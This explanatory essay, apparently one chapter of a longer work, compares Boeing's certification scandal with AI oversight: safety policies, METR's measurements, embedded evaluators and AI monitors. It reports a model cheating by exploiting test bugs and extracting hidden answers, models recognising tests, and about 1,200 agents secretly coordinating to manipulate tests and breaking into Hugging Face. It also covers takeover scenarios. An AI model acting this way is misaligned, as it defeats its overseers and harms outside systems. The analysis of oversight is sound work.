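In a 2019–20 survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Of the employees who replied, 52 percent said safety work had too few people and resources, and 49 percent thought the agency would not act on safety concerns. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to do so. But even if everyone who didn't reply trusted the agency to act, about one in eight of all the staff did not.

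### Managers against their own specialists

Where the FAA did have experts, its managers sometimes overruled them. Specialists objected that fragments from a failed engine could cut the cables that move the MAX's rudder. They also objected to weaker lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In both cases managers sided with Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture.

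Neither issue contributed to the crashes, and a manager may have good reasons to overrule an overly cautious specialist. But staff complained in the survey that managers did not explain such decisions, and that companies kept appealing to more senior managers until they got the answer they wanted. If managers had to give written reasons, Congress could at least check them.

### The 2020 Act and the door plug

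Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can act on important controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

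On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The panel, called a *door plug*, filled a space for an exit the airline did not need. Nobody died. The four bolts that should have held the plug were missing because workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair months earlier and put it back without the bolts. Boeing required a written record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made one. Investigators never established who did the work.

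The accident was only a partial test of the Act, which deals mainly with designs, because the door plug's design was sound as long as workers fitted the bolts. The accident also counts against the idea that the FAA only needed to do more of the work itself. Since 2019 FAA inspectors, not Boeing's designees, had issued the certificate that each new MAX was fit to fly, and they had approved this one. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft cannot see bolts behind a wall panel, so the check depended on Boeing's records. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem. In 2015 Boeing, which made billions of dollars a year, had agreed to pay only $12 million to settle 13 FAA investigations, many of them into problems it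 had failed to correct.

An expert panel required by the Act reported seven weeks after the blowout. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its designees in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still affect designees' pay and their chances of being laid off. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a designee to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the designee thought it did not meet the standards. Designees still came under pressure, but the system worked better than it had in 2016, because this designee had apparently given an honest judgment and the FAA found out about the pressure.

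### Production limits and returned powers

After the blowout, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Unlike a one-time fine, the cap cost Boeing money for as long as the FAA was dissatisfied. A limit on output is also fairly easy to enforce, because finished aircraft can be counted. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed Boeing's production lines. Boeing planned to reach 47 a month during 2026 and then keep raising production in steps of five, with the FAA's agreement each time.

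The FAA has returned delegated powers just as gradually. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to use designees for three years, when it could have granted five. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegate, because the FAA can compare the aircraft each side approved. The comparison will reveal common defects much sooner than rare ones.

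### Could the FAA have done better alone?

In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency, but even if the true figures were much lower, an office with 24 engineers could not have repeated the work of 1,500 designees. The engineers would probably have approved many things they had no time to read. More FAA work also does not guarantee a safe design. The FAA spent 200,000 hours certifying the 787, according to Boeing, and still had to ground the aircraft in 2013 because its batteries caught fire. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether the FAA should delegate at all.

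A few experienced FAA engineers with the ten-second test result and the details of the redesign could have questioned the single sensor, even if Boeing's staff did most of the certification work. The committee thinks that fully informed FAA staff would probably have spotted the danger. The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is a reason for some doubt, because by then the agency was short of good judgment as well as information. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not reassessed MCAS after the redesign, and the agency did not find that this broke any rule. That month the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If the fleet flew for 40 years, that would be about one crash every three years, and fewer at first because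 most of the aircraft had not been built yet. The second crash came within three months, so the estimate was probably much too low.

Foreign regulators had accepted the MAX largely because the FAA had approved it, so the number of approvals misled passengers about how many people had examined it. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the international findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the United States did.

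European and Canadian regulators then did their own reviews of the aircraft. They accepted Boeing's main fix, under which MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots. But they also wanted crews to be able to silence a false stall warning, an ability the FAA had not required. The European regulator got Boeing to promise a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data. In 2013, Boeing's managers had rejected an engineer's proposal for calculated airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Europe and Canada did so in January 2021, and China did so in December 2021.

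These reviews found useful things that the FAA had not asked for, without needing a large number of engineers. The reviewers had advantages that no regulator had in 2016. After two crashes, they knew which system to examine, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft in their markets until they were satisfied. They still relied on Boeing for most of the data.

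## Counterparts of these mechanisms in the oversight of AI

In late 2026, anyone outside an AI company who wants to check its models has much the same difficulty as the foreign regulators who re-examined the MAX, because the company holds most of the data. Developers and governments are trying or discussing versions of most of the mechanisms in the earlier cases:

| Case | Mechanism | What it required of the overseer | How it failed |
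|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks | Published target | An independent measure of results | Bad luck and bad judgment looked alike |
| Central banks | Dismissal or public override | A reason that others could check | Leaders used pressure and dismissal to get cheap credit |
| Generals | Questioning, then dismissal | Second opinions and figures to compare | Experts shared a mistake, and popular generals were hard to punish |
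| Nuclear weapons | Coded locks | Engineers who understood the locks better than the soldiers did | A lock could also block a valid order |
| Roman dictators | Short terms | Other officials with real power | Long commands made armies loyal to their generals |
| Mamluks | Training for loyalty | A personal bond with the soldiers | The loyalty did not pass to the master's heir |
| Coup-prone states | Rival forces | Forces with opposed interests | New forces provoked coup attempts |
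| Doctors | Licence from peers | Examiners as able as the candidates | Colleagues stayed silent or shut out competitors |
| Surgeons | Counting deaths | Many similar cases and honest records | Managers ignored the figures, and some surgeons avoided the sickest patients |
| Banks | Backtests of risk models | The ability to count | Rare losses did not show up, and weak banks understated their risk |
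| Boeing | Certification by the firm's staff | Enough experts to question the findings | Staff kept quiet, and the regulator lost expertise |

Oversight of AI involves two agents, the model and the company that built it. The model is an agent of the company, and the company is supposed to stay within limits that the public can accept. Outsiders usually have to go through the company to examine the model, so a secretive company can defeat even a very good test.

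### Safety policies as mandates

The nearest equivalent to a central bank's published target is a developer's own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both list capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to automate AI research, and describe the safeguards that should be in place by the time a model has those capabilities.

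The companies write these mandates for themselves and can rewrite them, whereas the Fed could not drop one of its two goals without a vote in Congress. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier version had promised a pause in development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new one it would not necessarily pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones will take the lead. That may well be true, but the old promise was always going to be hard to keep when it mattered, like the government's promise not to build levees in Kydland and Prescott's example, and nothing outside the company made it binding.

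Anthropic also decides whether its models have crossed its own thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, checked one such judgment in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the view of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research appeared to have been crossed too.

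Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company would soon publish its own analysis of how it measures up to the policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but the company still decides whether it has met the policy.

A word like "dramatic" is open to this sort of dispute, but a number might not settle it either, because AI progress is much harder to measure than inflation. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the policy had set a limit at twice the old rate, METR's evidence would have been consistent with a rate well below the limit or far above it.

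### A licence for an AI doctor

Some people have proposed literally licensing AI to practise medicine. The physician Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an AI system giving medical care should earn a licence much as a doctor does, by passing an examination, practising under supervision and then keeping to a defined range of work. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives that January would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it.

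Utah has tried a small part of this. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding pain medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew that class by itself. The company reported beforehand that its system had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases.

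This resembles the twenty supervised deliveries that New York once required of midwives. A sample of 250 cases is much better, but still too small to detect rare mistakes. If the software made a dangerous error in one renewal in 100, it would have only an 8 percent chance of getting through 250 without one, but if it made one in 1,000, the chance would be 78 percent. A pharmacist handling thousands of renewals would then see the error fairly often.

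Regulators who license a doctor also assume that he will be much the same person next year. A developer can replace a model overnight, and someone must then decide whether the new version needs a new examination, a question similar to whether the 737 MAX was a new aircraft. Flawed software will also repeat its mistake for every patient it serves, whereas a careless doctor harms only his own.

But software can build up a large record quickly, which helps an overseer. A regulator that kept collecting results after the first 250 cases could run something like Spiegelhalter's charts on each type of drug. This would be more useful than a stricter examination, provided the regulator learned which patients came to harm.

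### Measuring a model that cheats

METR's best-known measure of a model is its *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A simplified version of the idea is

$$\text{odds of success} = \frac{h}{t}$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $t$ is the length of the task. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, the odds of success are 40 to 60 and the horizon is about 11 hours. If METR discards the cheating, the odds are 40 to 30 and the horizon is 21 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 70 to 30 and the horizon is 37 hours.

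This problem arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task did not allow, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. It caught Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The results were:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
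|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. The lowest estimate also depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheating it missed counted as success.

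METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported much of it. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried. A developer that keeps training until its monitors stop finding cheating may have removed the habit or taught the model to hide it, and the monitoring record will be clean either way. Bank supervisors had a similarly clean record just before the financial crisis.

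OpenAI decided not to train against Sol's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR approved of this decision because a model penalised for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning may learn to leave them out.

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and METR saw Sol reason about the tests it was taking. A bank's backtest does not have quite this weakness, because it uses every trading day and so leaves the bank no unexamined days on which to take more risk. The AI equivalent would be monitoring models in ordinary use, although users' privacy makes this hard for anyone outside the company.

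Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one reason not to rely on tests of a finished model shortly before its release. Companies also use models internally for some time before releasing them, and harm can happen then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, which no test of the model can measure. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, concluded that outside evaluators need to work inside the companies. Apollo would benefit from this arrangement, but its reasons are good.

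### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's. He cited the government supervisors who sometimes work inside large banks. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised the same.

The promises proved difficult to put into a contract. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish "without editorial control". Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Both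 companies were worried about trade secrets, which is reasonable, but the facts a rival would most like to know are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, privileged legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects are not allowed to see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants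 s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

The two METR reviews of November came from an earlier project, but they give some idea of how redaction works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. He could be right. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's,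 though METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for things like deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

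OpenAI's four outside evaluators have more access than outsiders had before, but less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks the four are good choices and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the programme does not fulfil the promise.

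The restriction on conversations matters because Boeing's designees knew about the slow test pilot and did not tell the FAA. An engineer with a similar worry is unlikely to share it if the company first has to join the discussion. OpenAI's staff had another reason for caution after the company fired three employees who worked on safety in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals may make other employees more careful either way.

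In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, that some of its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Anthropic has since given METR stronger rights to publish than Gyges might have expected. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, which is the main flaw in the comparison with banks, since a bank cannot choose its government examiners or ask them to leave. According to Clubic, Anthropic also calls the comparison imperfect.

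Money could weaken independence too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That would pay for many more experts than the FAA had in its Boeing office, but a firm that earns a lot from testing Anthropic's models might be reluctant to offend Anthropic.

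One inexpensive improvement would be to decide, before an evaluation starts, what the evaluators will check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that the evaluators try to verify or refute them. The developer might claim, for instance, that its monitors cover every internal use of a model. A legislator could understand such a claim and the evaluators' finding without reading any code, and the developer would find it harder to change the question after a bad result.

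### Voluntary promises and legal powers

Anthropic and OpenAI both link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and President Trump has praised AI executives for policing themselves. It does not specify who pays the auditors, how much they can see or to whom they report, so OpenAI's narrow pilots may well satisfy it.

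The European Union has much stronger powers on paper, and a developer cannot end its oversight by cancelling a contract. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

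But the Commission needs people who can use these powers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says the Commission's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, which recalls the FAA's dependence on Boeing. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, which could help if enough of them don't also work for the developers.

### Who can stop a model

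Switching off a model is physically much easier than dismissing a popular general, because the company that runs it usually owns or rents the computers. But companies also have reasons to keep their models running, and they made most of the decisions to hold back in 2026. In April Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller training and tests continued, then restarted it at the end of the month. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* specifies that this was not a pause on all research or products.

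These decisions may have been costly, and they show that a developer will sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed, whereas Boeing could not raise MAX production until the FAA was satisfied.

The American government has influenced the release of an AI model without a formal order. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had planned a broad release of GPT-5.6 but began with a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. A private request can work quickly, but Congress and the public may not learn the reason for it or be able to judge whether the reason was good. Australia's public procedure for overruling its central bank deals with both problems.

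ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The suit may lead to a binding order, but Lisa Cook's case shows that litigation over control of an institution can be slow. A developer might release several more models before the court rules on an earlier one.

Amodei's call for a slower pace has not slowed his own company either, at least on METR's figures, which cover work from before and shortly after his essay. He would say that Anthropic cannot safely slow down alone. If every leading developer thinks the same, a slowdown will require action by somebody with power over all of them.

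### AI systems that check one another

AI systems can read other systems' work much faster than people can, so developers already use them as monitors. These monitors could work somewhat like the rival forces that rulers use to prevent coups. But rival forces are useful because their interests are opposed, and two copies of the same model have no opposed interests unless someone gives them a reason to disagree.

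In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were supposed to work in isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. Törnberg (2026) recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their tests. About 700 then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out more about how the tests worked.

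This case shows that systems meant to be separate can cooperate without anyone telling them to. It was not a failed attempt at counterbalancing, because the agents were not monitoring one another. Still, an overseer would have been badly wrong to treat the 1,200 agents as 1,200 independent chances to hear about a problem.

Even copies of an AI that do not cooperate or communicate can make the same mistake. Shared mistakes also weaken the two-person rule for launching missiles. Suppose that an AI monitor misses 10 percent of bad actions. If a second monitor's misses are independent, both will miss only 1 percent. If half of the first monitor's misses instead come from a blind spot the two share, both will miss about 5.3 percent, and adding a hundred more copies with that blind spot could not bring the figure below 5 percent.

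Törnberg, writing about AI systems that do scientific research, recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, from different families of models. Each should record its judgment before seeing the others'. Institutions should also track which model produced what, so that people can look for errors with a common source. These precautions are sensible, but they will help less if different companies train their models on much the same text. Törnberg also says that rules designed for people need testing before anyone assumes they work on AI.

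*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending checks and balances to society as a whole. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor beside people, the state and businesses, on the grounds that they already exercise power, but does not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. The idea helps people notice when a company's model has gained influence that no regulator is responsible for. But if one company controls several supposedly separate systems, counting them as an actor may obscure who is in charge. Somebody still has to be accountable for each system, and Törnberg suggests that this should be an identifiable person or organisation.

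### Overseers out of practice

All of these mechanisms need people who can recognise a bad result. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that an overseer has to understand a system well enough to detect its failures, and that some organisations add a person merely to approve what the software has already decided. A second reviewer can catch a mistake that the first overlooked, but adds nothing if neither understands that kind of mistake. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI that changes complex code, where even the programmers often do not know what a change will affect.

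Using AI may also make people worse at the work they are checking. The World Economic Forum's article argues that people keep their skills through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots trusted an automated warning system too much. In some of these studies, the pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time even though they had the information needed to notice the problem.

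The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 four clinics in Poland began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop was six percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

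This result is worrying, but it does not prove that the doctors had lost their skill. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the clinics were much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations in all. Even with the AI, doctors in that period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which is below the original rate without it, so busier doctors or healthier patients could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, in which case they might recover fairly quickly once they stopped using it.

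The World Economic Forum's article proposes regular work without AI as a remedy, much as pilots practise flying by hand. If the AI improves the work, what is done without it will be worse. Suppose the difference between 25.3 and 22.4 percent is real, and a hospital reserves a quarter of its examinations for practice. Out of every 1,000 patients, 250 would be examined without AI, and in about seven of those the doctors would miss adenomas that the software would have helped them find.

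## Whether the comparison holds for AI far more capable than people

Regular practice without AI can preserve a doctor's skills, but it cannot keep her level with software that continues to improve. The software might eventually get so far ahead that she could no longer tell whether it was right. Rost argues that oversight would then fail in a way it has not with bankers or generals. He calls the capability gap "bounded" while the overseer can evaluate the agent independently, and "radical" once that ability is too weak to support the usual checks.

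### One ability behind several checks

Rost uses central banks as an example of how overseers can hold an actor accountable when its judgment exceeds theirs by a limited amount. A legislature can read a central bank's minutes, make the governor testify, and replace her when her term ends. These checks are fairly separate, so the legislature can still closely question the governor of a bank that publishes little, or replace a governor who testifies persuasively.

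The checks on a central bank all need someone outside the bank who can judge its work. Minutes are useful only to a reader who can follow them, and testimony only to a legislator who can recognise a bad answer. A president who dismisses a governor for poor results has to know that the results were poor. This requirement is easy to overlook with central banks because legislators employ economists who can judge the bank's work.

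All three checks would miss a failure that the overseer cannot recognise, much as AI monitors that share a blind spot would all miss the same bad action.

To find out what else would fail, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution, with authority over a limited task such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend or replace it, and they have to renew its mandate regularly. He assumes that it is at least trying to do its job, so the problems he finds do not depend on a hostile machine. He then applies six requirements:

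| Requirement | Question | What goes wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | They cannot follow the reasons | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself, and penalise it? | Both depend on judging its work | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It may be able to get around the controls | Contingent, though disputed |
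| Non-domination | Can people contest what it does? | It could interfere with them at will, even if it never did | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | It does nearly everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better design might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Too much depends on a single system | Better design might help |

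Contingent failures come from technical limits that research might remove. Better institutions might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, for example by using several AI systems that check one another. Rost thinks no institution would fix the remaining two, because political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher Philip Pettit, for instance, holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, however kindly that person acts. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that has the power. Rost objects that there is no institution to reform when the power comes from the capability gap itself.

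The European Union already has some trouble with subsidiarity. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed law on workers' collective action was not the EU's business. Their objection was only advisory, and when the European Commission withdrew the proposal, it said it had done so because member governments did not support the law. An AI system that outperformed every parliament would be even harder to confine, because legislatures would have good reasons to give it more work, especially in a crisis.

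Rost's case for a failure of legitimacy depends on distinguishing hidden reasoning from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its maker kept the method secret. The maker chose secrecy for commercial reasons and could have ended it by disclosing the method. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible as well, because it would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways that people can follow.

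That conclusion is too hasty, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a colleague can check in a week. Rost accepts that if the reasoning is merely hidden, the failure of legitimacy belongs in his contingent class. His classes are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Accountability depends on the same ability to evaluate the agent as legitimacy and non-domination do, and he concedes that "contingent" may understate the problem.

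Rost's argument might seem circular, because he takes several of his requirements from theories that demand reasons citizens can follow, then applies them to a system whose reasons, by definition, citizens cannot follow. He replies that a rigged test would fail every institution, whereas his gives mixed results. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while emergency powers do badly on corrigibility. He adds that an AI's failure may reveal a gap in the theory rather than a fault in the AI.

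This is a reasonable defence of the requirements, but it doesn't cover a radical gap as he defines it. If a gap counts as radical only when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the checks to work, the checks fail by definition. The practical question is how capable an AI system has to be before the checks fail, and on which tasks.

### Reading a score and judging what it means

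A member of Congress can see that 3.5 percent inflation is above a 2 percent target without having a mind like Kevin Warsh's. A bank supervisor could count the days when losses exceeded a model's prediction even if a superintelligence had written the model.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess as an example of a superhuman ability that people can still measure. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a computer's moves. By the late 1990s their grades would have been misleading, because the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. Programmers instead had the programs play one another and counted the wins. People can measure self-driving cars in much the same way, by counting accidents.

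Medicine is a harder case. If an AI system detects a cancer that no radiologist can see, it will appear to have raised a false alarm, at least until somebody checks on the patient a year later. Manheim thinks that if it prescribes a drug doctors consider dangerous, they will reject the advice and never learn that it was right. A randomised trial could settle the matter by counting deaths, but doctors would first have to agree to give patients a treatment they believe is harmful.

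Rost's stronger objection to relying on scores is that a very capable agent can foresee how people will measure it and influence the result. It may also be the only one able to tell whether the measure still reflects what people care about. Even JPMorgan's traders, with only human abilities, hid some of their losses by choosing favourable prices. The usual defence is to have somebody else produce the figures, as a statistics office does for inflation, but this is weaker if the agent can mislead the statisticians too.

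People can therefore read an AI's score without help from minds as capable as the AI, but they may need that help to decide what the score means, as Congress needs economists to tell the Fed's mistakes from its bad luck. A good score is also weak evidence of loyalty, since al-Salih's mamluks served him well for years before they killed his son. Rost comes close to accepting that people can read the score without such help when he suggests restricting a superintelligent system to areas where people can judge it by its results.

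### Do cleverer agents cost more?

Economists have studied disloyal agents for half a century, and their models mostly predict modest losses. The economist Robin Hanson relied on this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become extremely good at meeting goals that are easy to measure, such as raising company profits or reducing complaints to the police, while neglecting what people really want. In his scenario, some systems also start seeking influence for themselves, until people can no longer regain control.

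Hanson's argument concerns *agency rents*, the extra that an agent earns because others cannot see everything it knows and does. The heavy user's gain of 4 in Arrow's utility example is one such rent. Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people with more capable agents lose more but also gain more. Economists have not found that cleverer agents are more troublesome. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict limited losses, so he thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to explain why.

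Most principal-agent models assume that the principal and the agent are both perfectly rational. Very few have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, so the assumption of a perfectly rational agent is a weaker reason than it seems for applying the models to AI far more capable than people. The models also usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an AI system doing something disastrous that nobody had thought of.

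The results also depend heavily on the mix of customers. In Arrow's example, the utility can sell both packages and let each heavy user keep a gain of 4, or drop the small package and charge heavy users the full markup of 20. Selling both earns slightly more if 70 percent of customers are heavy users, but dropping the small package earns more if 75 percent are, and the rent then falls from 4 to zero. A model this sensitive to a small change in that mix cannot support many conclusions about agents as unfamiliar as advanced AI.

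The size of an agent's rents also does not show what the agent does with its gains. A palace guard who is slightly overpaid and later murders the sultan has collected only a small rent. Christiano's scenario does not require large rents either, since AI systems could earn ordinary ones and later use the influence they had gained.

Hanson himself lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. AI systems may well meet several of these, which gives some cause for concern. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that they could coordinate without permission.

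Hanson also asked his readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* with a list of rulers whose advisers had turned on them. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, took the throne in 1483. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions that punish serious disloyalty, whereas a regent who controls the army has much less to fear.

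A commenter objected that Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers proves little without a comparison to adult rulers. If advisers overthrew adults just as often, the gap in wisdom made no difference. Nobody in the exchange had the figures. Even a higher rate among children would be hard to interpret, because a child king usually lacks loyal troops as well as good judgment. The list also includes the Guangxu Emperor of China, who was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest in 1898.

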